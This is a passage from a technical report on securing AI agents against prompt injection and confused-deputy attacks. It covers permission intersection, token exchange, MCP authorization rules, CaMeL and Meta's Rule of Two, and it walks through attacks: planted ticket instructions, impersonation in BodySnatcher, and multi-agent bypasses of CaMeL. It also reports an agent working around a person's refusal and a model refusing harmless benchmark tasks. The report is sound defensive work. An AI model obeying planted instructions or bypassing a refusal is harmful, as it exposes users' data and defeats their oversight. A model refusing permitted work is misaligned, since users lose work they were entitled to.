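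An agent cannot be a confused deputy if the software refuses every action that the user isn't allowed to perform. The software can enforce this by carrying out only actions that both the user and the agent are allowed to perform. This rule also lets the company give an agent fewer permissions than the people it serves.

A third set, T, contains the actions that the current task needs. What the agent may do at a given moment, E, is then the overlap of all three:

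E = U ∩ A ∩ T

Each action in these sets combines an operation with an item, such as "read Lena's payroll record". The framework's arrows are too coarse to represent such actions because they don't distinguish reading a record from changing it.

Suppose Lena, an employee, asks a help-desk agent why her pay fell this month.

| Action | Lena may (U) | Agent may (A) | Task needs (T) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
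| Read Lena's payroll record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read a colleague's payroll record | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Change Lena's bank details | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Look up a colleague's telephone number | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Reset a colleague's password | No | Yes | No | Refused |

If Lena instead asks for a colleague's payroll record, the software refuses because she does not have permission to read it, even though the agent does and the task requires it. A list of what the task needs cannot replace the user's permissions, because the user largely decides what the task is.

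Limiting the agent's access to what the task needs matters most when the user has wide permissions. A payroll manager who may read all 5,000 employees' records might ask the agent about Lena's pay. The manager and the agent both have permission to read all 5,000 records, so an instruction planted in one record could send the agent to any other. The task needs only Lena's record, so a limit based on the task would prevent the agent from reading the other 4,999.

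The hardest part of the rule is specifying T in a form that software can enforce. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, points out that letting the model define T would be circular and therefore unsafe, because the planted text that corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the list of permitted calls. For routine work, developers can define T in advance. Opening a pay enquiry might let the agent read one payroll record, with the employee number taken from the login. If the model chooses among ten such procedures, planted text might make it choose the wrong one, but the attacker would gain no more than the most powerful of the ten allows. Open-ended requests are harder because nobody has listed the permissions they need, so a company may have to settle for U ∩ A.

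ServiceNow's role masking already limits an agent to roles that both the requester and the agent are allowed to use. A Copilot Studio agent that runs with its maker's credentials breaks this rule, because it uses the maker's permissions instead of the requester's.

### One token with two identities

The payroll service can apply the rule only if it can identify both the person and the agent. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe a way to give it both. Their standard, RFC 8693, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. A program hands in one token and receives another that is suitable for the next service. For Lena's question, it could work like this:

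1. Lena logs in to the help-desk chat. The company's authorization server, the part of the identity system that issues tokens, gives the chat software a token that identifies her.
2. The model produces a tool call for her payroll record. The software sends the authorization server Lena's token and another that identifies the agent. It names the payroll service as the destination and asks for permission to read.
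3. The authorization server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for Lena. It then issues a new token.
4. The software attaches the new token to its request. The payroll service checks the token, and then checks whether Lena may read that record.
5. The payroll service repeats both checks on every later call.

| Part of the new token | Value | What the payroll service can refuse |
|---|---|---|
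| Subject | Lena | Access to records that Lena may not read |
| Actor | Help-desk agent | Actions that this agent may not perform |
| Audience | Payroll service | Tokens meant for another service |
| Scope | Read pay records | Changes to bank details |
| Expiry | 60 seconds | Use of the token after that time |

The standard makes the agent's own token optional. If the software submits only Lena's token, the new token doesn't name the agent, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The payroll service then cannot distinguish the agent from Lena. It can still enforce her permissions, but it relies on the authorization server to have applied the agent's narrower ones, and in its log it will look as if she read the record herself. A company that wants to investigate incidents should require both tokens.

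A single token for several services can also grant more than the agent needs. Under the standard, every scope in a token applies at every service listed in it. Suppose the agent has to read a payroll record and update a support ticket. If it requests one token with "read" and "update" for both services, it gets four permissions, including permission to update payroll. Separate tokens, one to read payroll and one to update tickets, would give it only the two permissions it needs.

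Short lifetimes matter because anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it. The tokens in the standard's examples last a minute and an hour, but it sets no maximum. It also doesn't link the new token to the old one. If the company locks Lena's account just after the exchange, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to cancel it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, also recommends tying tokens to a cryptographic key, so a thief would need the key as well.

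The standard leaves most of the policy to whoever runs the authorization server. A company could follow it exactly and still issue tokens with every permission Lena has, because the server narrows the permissions only if someone has written a rule requiring it.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, whose current access rules are in *Authorization* (28 July 2026). A program must name the tool server it wants to use when it requests a token, and must send the token with every request to that server. The server must reject any token issued for another service.

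A tool server often has to call another service, such as the directory behind a lookup tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the token it received and requires it to obtain a separate one. Otherwise, the other service might treat the forwarded token as already checked by the tool server when it was not.

These rules limit where a stolen or misdirected token works, but they do not require the second token to identify the original user. A tool server could check Lena's token correctly and then query the directory with its own service account, which may have access to everything. Unless the server also checked Lena's permissions, it would still be a confused deputy while following the token rules.

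The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists a related mistake, in which a server treats the scopes in a token as sufficient and checks nothing further. A scope for reading pay records, for example, doesn't specify whose records may be read. The document also advises servers to take a user's identity from the verified token, not from a value supplied by the calling program. ServiceNow's chat interface had a similar flaw because it accepted an email address in the message as the user's identity.

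The protocol recommends that programs start with few scopes and request more when a tool needs them. But it also recommends that each new request include the scopes the program already has, so that it doesn't lose access it needs for other work. An agent that starts with directory lookups, then gains permission to update tickets and later to reset passwords, will still have all three permissions the next time it does a lookup. Text planted in the result of that lookup could then trigger a reset. Because the protocol only recommends accumulating scopes, a developer can instead keep a separate, short-lived token for resets and discard it after use.

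In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) describes the July revision as turning lessons from confused-deputy failures into requirements. But the protocol still makes authorization optional, so these requirements apply only to developers who choose to implement it.

### Frameworks that leave the check to developers

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a ready-made package that runs the model and its tool calls. Two studies in 2026 examined whether popular frameworks check a tool call before running it. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, read the public code of three frameworks and published the results in June. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), who work for VotalAI, a company that sells access control for agents, covered an overlapping set of frameworks in *Delegation Without Trust* at the end of August.

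Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes between limiting which tools an agent has and checking what it does with them. For example, a framework may let an agent use only a refund tool and require the amount to be a number, but still accept any amount and any recipient. Dantuluri and Sundi examine a broader set of eight requirements, including narrowing permissions at each hand-off and making access decisions outside the model.

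| Software | How the studies examined it | Built-in authorization of tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Code and tests | None |
| LlamaIndex | Code and a test | None |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Code | Limits on tools and on the account key, but not on each payment |
| CrewAI | Code | None |
| AutoGen | Code | None |
| Model Context Protocol | Written rules | Partial |

Mellafe Zuvic's test used fixed text in place of a hijacked model's output. The text contained a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's ordinary procedure carried out the change on a simulated payment system. LlamaIndex had the same gap. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and found that it let through calls outside the agent's task.

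The studies agree on LangGraph, so that finding is fairly secure. These frameworks do not claim to control access, and developers can add their own checks or require a person's approval, so the finding doesn't reveal a bug. The danger is that a developer may assume the framework has already checked the call.

Dantuluri and Sundi's rating of the Model Context Protocol is less certain because it depends on how they read the rules. In one table, they give the protocol partial credit for replacing keys and cancelling access but none for audit records. In another, they reverse all three ratings. They also give it full credit for short-lived tokens, which the protocol only recommends.

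Many servers don't check who is calling. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live servers that use the protocol, in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. All 119 OAuth servers tested in the survey had at least one authentication flaw.

### What the proposed fixes achieved

Mellafe Zuvic's fix, ScopeGate, is a program that checks each tool call before it runs. It refuses calls that use tools not on the company's list, contain values the company has not approved, make payments above a ceiling, or lack a label to prevent accidental repetition. It also refuses the call if anything goes wrong during the check.

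ScopeGate blocked the payout change that LangChain had carried out, and all 48 prepared attempts to get past it. Those attempts had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which let through a payment whose amount was "not a number". That version only checked whether the amount exceeded the ceiling, a comparison that is always false for this value. ScopeGate now checks that the amount is a real number within the permitted range. This kind of error is easy to make, so a company that writes its own checks should test them with strange values.

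In another test, a language model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, 40 times in all. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate blocked every one. Mellafe Zuvic also reports that three models each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and that ScopeGate blocked every attempt. For each model, the nine later refusals add little evidence to the first, because ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same request. ScopeGate also allowed all ten harmless calls in one test, but ten calls are too few to predict how often it would obstruct ordinary work.

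For password resets, ScopeGate would need a separate list of approved accounts for each requester. The payout test had one legitimate account, so the list could contain only that account. A help-desk agent may have good reason to reset any of 5,000 people's accounts. If the list contained all 5,000, ScopeGate would approve Lena's request to reset a colleague's password. The software would have to put only Lena's account on the list when she logs in. This fits Mellafe Zuvic's condition that the list must come from data the company controls and stay fixed during the conversation.

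Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that issues the agent's tokens and checks every tool call. When one agent hands work to another, the broker issues a new token that has the same permissions or fewer, works only for the receiving agent, and soon expires. Cancelling a token also cancels every token derived from it.

The researchers tested the broker in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions and 2,000 random hand-offs. A hijacked agent could perform all 8,100 actions with one shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The lower figure mostly reflects how small the researchers made the tasks, since the agent could do exactly what its task allowed. More usefully, that figure did not depend on the size of the environment, so a company could add thousands of records without giving a hijacked agent any more access.

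The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens and resisted 11 attacks on its design. Any system that checks signatures properly should reject random forgeries, so that result is weak evidence that a real installation would be secure, since a mistake in the rules is more likely there than a broken signature. The tests did not include a live model, and the researchers have not released the code. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so developers have no reason to skip it to save time.

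Neither fix prevents a hijacked agent from misusing the actions it is still allowed to take. If the task is to reset one password, the agent can still reset it at the wrong time.

### Unfinished standards for agent identity

A company can build such checks for its own agents today. Agents from different suppliers also need a common way to identify themselves and the people they act for, but the standards for this are incomplete. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's concept paper of February 2026 received over 600 formal responses. The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, has not decided whether a demonstration project is the best next step.

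In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a proposal at the IETF, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose combining existing standards instead of inventing new ones. They work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. Their proposal joins OAuth with WIMSE, a set of drafts on how running programs prove their identity to each other. In June minutes from the IETF (2026), a supporter said the proposal felt like a "shopping list of standards" and left the relationship between OAuth and WIMSE unclear. The WIMSE working group later adopted the proposal, and by September had replaced it with its own draft.

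The parts it relies on are also unfinished. IETF minutes show that in July the group was still working on the format programs would use to present their identity, and that in June the OAuth group was sorting through competing proposals, several with the same acronym.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has a specification called AuthZEN that gives software a standard way to query a separate policy service about whether, for example, Lena may read a certain record. With one policy service, a company could write an access rule once and apply it to every agent.

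NIST argues in its post that companies can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow scopes for a single service. This is a good reason not to wait for new standards. The current ones cover almost everything an agent needs to read one company's payroll records.

### People who cannot log in

A locked-out person has no authenticated permissions to delegate. The framework's definition of a confused deputy covers only authenticated users, so it doesn't apply to this visitor. The overlap rule still applies, so if U contains only what any stranger may do, such as read public help pages and start an account recovery, the agent can do no more than that for the visitor.

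This is the right result, because the agent can start a recovery but cannot decide who owns the account. Delegated access cannot supply the proof that the recovery service needs. If a company gives the agent a service account to get around this, it recreates the confused deputy problem.

### Administrators with wide permissions

For an administrator, U may contain nearly every action in the system, so the company has to rely on A and T. In Costello's test with the planted ticket, limiting the agent to the ticket the administrator asked about would have stopped it from opening the confidential one.

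Limiting the task is harder when the task itself is dangerous. For example, an administrator may ask an agent to give a new employee the role named in a ticket. If an attacker wrote the ticket, it can name the wrong role, and the agent can still assign it because assigning a role is part of the task. The administrator should choose the person and the role on a separate screen, and the software should allow only that combination.

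Companies can also keep administrator permissions out of routine work. An administrator could use the agent through an ordinary account and log in separately to make a sensitive change. This is less convenient, but instructions planted in an everyday ticket could not make the agent use administrator permissions. Asking for approval before every action is a poor substitute because people stop reading the requests. NIST notes that some people have done this with repeated login prompts.

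### Long chains of agents

When agents hand work to other agents, the request can lose the original user's identity. Token exchange can preserve that identity and list every agent that has handled the request. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) notes that existing audit records do not consistently include these delegation relationships.

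The list is useful to investigators, but under the rules of Jones and colleagues, a service must base its decisions only on the user and the agent now calling it. Suppose an agent that reads strangers' emails passes a request to a records agent, which calls the payroll service. The payroll service can see that the email agent took part, but it must not refuse the request for that reason. The authorization server would instead have to reduce the permissions when the email agent hands over the work, which the standard permits but does not require.

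*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent these agents across different kinds of token. A service might therefore not recognise the agent named in a token from another company. Transaction Tokens, another proposal that NIST mentions, would carry a request's details along the chain and help narrow permissions along the way.

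If permissions can only narrow at each hand-off, the first agent must hold every permission that later agents will need. That agent often reads the user's messages and documents, which makes it the most exposed to instructions planted in them. A company can reduce the risk by having ordinary software, which doesn't follow instructions in the text, request a separate token for each specialist agent.

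Surapani and colleagues note that delegation chains may branch and rejoin, so one agent may work on requests from several people. If it combines their permissions, Lena might receive an answer based on records that only her manager may read. If it uses only the permissions they share, it may be unable to finish either person's work. It is safer to run the requests separately, with no shared memory.

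The overlap rule applies to each action separately, even in a short chain. An employee may look up any colleague's telephone number, so an agent that looks up all 5,000 numbers never exceeds that employee's permissions. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such accumulation among the main unsolved problems. A daily limit on lookups works only if each person's count carries over when the agent hands the work to another agent or requests a new token.

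## Designs that limit what untrusted text can make an agent do

An administrator's agent may have permission to carry out a planted instruction. The agents in Costello's ticket test never exceeded the administrator's permissions, so delegated access could not have stopped them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives the example of an instruction to delete a file. The instruction and the resulting action can be identical whether the user or a stranger wrote the instruction, but the deletion is a breach only if a stranger did. To tell the two cases apart, software would have to identify which piece of text led the model to act, and nobody can reliably determine that from a model's output.

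Researchers have therefore designed agents in which the model that chooses actions never reads untrusted text, or in which such text cannot trigger anything harmful.

### Why prompt injection may never go away

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He advises companies to reduce its likelihood and the damage it can do. He suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

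He predicts only that some risk will remain, which is consistent with the best models' low failure rates. He warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether and against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always reword the instruction. He finds monitoring more useful. Attackers usually need several tries to perfect an attack, so a run of failed tool calls can reveal one early.

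His post includes a design rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model reads someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that had read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger is allowed to do. The rule is easy to understand and would stop many attacks, but it would also stop an administrator's agent from doing much useful work after opening an ordinary support ticket.

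### A fixed menu and a fixed plan

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) similarly hold that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger harmful actions. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can guarantee this with current models, so each of their six patterns limits the agent to a narrower job.

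In the strictest pattern, the model only matches a request to a fixed menu of actions and never receives the results. A customer-service agent might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the settings page to change a password. Text planted in a record cannot influence the model, because the record never reaches it. However, the pattern allows actions with blanks for the model to fill in, and these can be dangerous. A menu that included "send a reset link to this address" would not have protected Instagram's users if the model took the address from the chat.

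A less strict pattern lets the agent read untrusted text only after it has fixed its plan. For example, if a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add another tool call or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

The agent can also give each document to a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, one model per file answers only whether the file is an invoice, and the agent emails the invoices to the accounts department. A malicious file can cause the agent to send it by mistake, but cannot affect how the agent handles the other files. This design would suit sorting support tickets into a few categories, but not writing summaries, because a summary is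 free text and can pass on a planted instruction.

These patterns mainly protect an honest user from other people's text. In BodySnatcher, the system treated the attacker's message as the administrator's own request, so a plan based on that request would have carried out the attacker's instructions.

### How CaMeL tracks where a value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work but never reads untrusted text. Another, the quarantined model, reads the text but cannot use tools. CaMeL adds labels that record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Suppose an administrator asks for a summary of a certain ticket to go to a colleague named Priya:

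1. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, has the quarantined model summarise it, and emails the summary to Priya.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the ticket and labels the text with its source and its permitted readers.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the software gives the summary the same labels.
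4. Before the email tool runs, the software checks the labels against the company's rules. It sends the summary only if Priya may read the ticket.

An instruction in the ticket could make the summary false but could not add a recipient. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms in a formal model that planted text cannot add tool calls when planning and reading are separate in this way.

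The labels matter when the program combines data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the usual rule, under which a result is at least as restricted as everything that went into it. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, and the agent makes z from x and y, then

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The software may send a piece of text only to people who are allowed to read every source used to produce it. If 12 people may read one ticket and only three of them may read another, only those three may receive a summary of both.

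In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the design after what he called two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Researchers have tested CaMeL mostly on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace, where an attacker plants instructions in the material the agent reads. *AgentSys* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) compare CaMeL with newer designs on this benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tests CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its label checks.

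| Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed in the comparison | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys*, using GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 64% with no defence | 0% |
| *SecureClaw* | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking only | 37.5% | 67% to 71% with CaMeL's checks off | 0 of 588 |

All three groups were promoting their own designs, but they agree closely. CaMeL stopped every attack, but an agent using it completed about half as many ordinary tasks. It also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the typical task used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as without a defence.

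Some tasks fail because the checks block something the user wanted. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, the amount and recipient come from a document that someone else wrote, which the rules treat as dangerous. Other tasks fail because the planning model must write its program without seeing any results. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that CaMeL's results with MiniMax-M2.7 depended on whether the model reliably wrote a program that the software could read.

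Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons are unfair to designs like CaMeL. The comparisons count every task an undefended agent completes, even though a careful company would require a person to approve each important action, but they count only the tasks a secure agent completes without help. The objection is a good one for help desks, where few companies would want an undefended agent to change accounts unattended.

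Later designs have recovered many of the lost tasks. AgentSys completed 64% of tasks, and 0.78% of attacks against it succeeded. Garby and colleagues built an agent that completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Its planner can approve certain uses of untrusted data before reading any of it. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where the data came from cannot solve this, because the user asked the agent to follow the file.

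Agents that operate a screen with clicks are harder to protect because the planner cannot know in advance what will appear on the screen. Companies may want such agents for old administration software that has no other interface. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the planner writes a program with branches for every situation it expects. This design kept up to 57% of the best models' performance, but an attacker could still influence which branch the agent took, for example with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a later design that completed 53.6% of tasks, compared with 55.1% for an undefended agent and 13.2% for a CaMeL-based one, but took about three times as long as the undefended agent.

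### Gaps in the tracking

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss information that a program reveals by leaving a value unchanged. Suppose a program sets a value to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. A final value of "yes" then reveals that the balance was not low. CaMeL labels the value as secret only when the program changes it, so it treats the unchanged "yes" as public and lets the agent send it to anyone. This gap is probably hard to exploit, because planted text cannot directly make the planner write such a program.

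Each check also covers only one tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL has no natural way to express a rule about a whole run. For example, a company could not easily require that every password reset eventually leads to a notice to the account holder. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL trusts the first request, which an impersonator would exploit.

Passing work between agents creates a more serious gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) connected three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated this text as data. But the agent in charge included the summary in its request to the third agent, which sends messages.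 That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

This resembles how ServiceNow's agents enlist one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the problem can arise in any such system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted text. Their fix gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the software refuses any instruction that contains data from a tool.

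They tested the repair with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL in each agent, and none with the repair. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even with no defence, so the test could not measure a benefit for that model. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the well-known test with attacks.

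On another benchmark, separate copies of CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. The repair lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest two. The protection therefore seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. However, these tests had no rules about who may read what, and such rules would probably reduce task completion further.

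### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can apply a much simpler test before it builds anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, lists three properties that make prompt injection dangerous in combination:

- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

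In one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change data or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person or "another reliable means of validation" must check what it does. In Meta's example, a spam email tells an email assistant to forward the user's private messages. The attack fails if the assistant reads only trusted senders' emails, has no access to private messages, or can send mail only to trusted recipients.

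The rule is easy to remember, and developers can apply it without new software. But an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For example, an agent that reads private records and a stranger's ticket, but cannot change anything, could give an administrator false advice about whose account to reset. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a version of Meta's diagram that labelled every pair "Safe", although Meta's text says only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

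The three properties are also matters of degree. Kim and colleagues, for example, rate similar properties on a scale from no outside data to arbitrary outside data. An agent that can read the whole payroll is far more dangerous than one that can look up one telephone number, though both have access to private data.

The limit to one session also has a weakness, because anything the agent has written remains after a new session clears what the model has read. If an agent copies planted text into a record, an agent in a later session may read it as trusted company data. Developers would have to keep a label on the record showing where the text came from.

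Instagram's recovery assistant seems to have had all three properties. It took messages from strangers, reached the account system and could start a password reset. Meta's own rule therefore required a person or another reliable check. The comparison of email addresses could have counted as that check, and only a test of the software would have revealed that it didn't work.

### Human approval as part of the design

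When a company can't remove any of the three properties, it usually relies on human approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval requests in 15 commercial systems, most of which require approval for every command or outside call. Some require it once for a whole plan. Others, such as OpenAI's programming agent Codex, work freely in a closed environment and need approval only to act outside it. Approval of a whole plan works best if the software then prevents any departure from it.

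The approver's identity must not be in doubt. An administrator can reasonably approve what their agent does with a stranger's ticket. But if approval happens in the same channel as the request, an impersonator can approve their own attack, as Costello did in BodySnatcher.

An approver also needs to see what an action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request did not give them enough information to judge. The requests typically showed a command, such as one to run a setup script, but not what it would do to the files. For a support ticket, "Copy text from a confidential ticket into a ticket that its submitter can read?" is a better question than "Update record?" because it gives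 the administrator a reason to refuse.

Ordinary software should write that question from the tool call, because a model that has read planted text might describe the action misleadingly. Even then, a careful reader cannot see some attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an agent could hide stolen data in an email as invisible characters.

People also stop paying attention when they approve similar requests all day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company should therefore be wary of software that learns from past approvals to stop asking. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another method. A refusal should block the outcome the person objected to, not just one way of reaching it.

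Asking for approval less often may not be enough to make people careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants wrote rules in advance for what the agent could always do, never do, or do only after asking. They saw fewer requests for actions beyond the task than participants who used ordinary approval, but approved more of them. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead under these rules.

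An agent that tracks where data came from can ask for approval only when it is needed. Kolluri and colleagues found that this tracking cut approvals by up to a third compared with asking about every important action, with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of text once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email instead of each job. But the user then has to spot a planted instruction among the ten, and one mistake lets the agent carry it out. The researchers assumed that people would approve the requests in harmless tasks, so they did not measure how often people would notice an attack.

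### The planted ticket against each design

In Costello's test, an agent that sorted tickets read the attacker's ticket and brought in a second agent, which opened a confidential ticket and copied its text somewhere the attacker could read it. The designs would interrupt this attack at different points.

| Design | Where the attack should stop | How it could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | The model never reads the ticket | A menu item passes the ticket to a less restricted agent |
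| Plan settled before reading | The first agent cannot enlist the second | The plan includes looking up "related tickets", and the planted text chooses which |
| Separate reader with fixed categories | The first agent receives only a category | The ticket gets the wrong category, but nothing leaks |
| CaMeL in each agent | The first agent cannot enlist the second | The plan already passes a summary to the second agent, and no rule limits who may read the copied text |
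| CaMeL with separate inputs for instructions and data | The second agent's planner never reads the planted text | The administrator asks the agents to do whatever the ticket requests |
| Privileges drop to the author's | The second agent cannot open the confidential ticket | The handover restores the administrator's permissions |
| Rule of Two | At the reading, the lookup or the copying, depending on which property the company removes | The company counts each agent's properties separately |
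| Human approval | The administrator refuses the copying | The request is vague, or the administrator approves it out of habit |

A company could easily misapply the Rule of Two by checking each agent separately. If one agent reads strangers' tickets and another edits records, each might pass on its own. But if they can call each other, together they have all three properties, so the company has to count them as one agent.

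CaMeL's label checks could stop the copying even if the planted text reached the second agent. That agent would open the confidential ticket itself, so the software would label the ticket's text with the people allowed to read it, and the attacker would not be among them. The company would need a rule that covers ticket edits as well as email, because the attacker in this case received the data through an edit.

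The hardest case is an administrator who tells the agent to "deal with this ticket". Help-desk tickets are requests for action, so the administrator wants the agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its checks on a task to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The planner wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool call the file named, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose any of the tools. A safer agent would only propose a routine procedure and, as with role assignments, let the administrator choose the account and the change.
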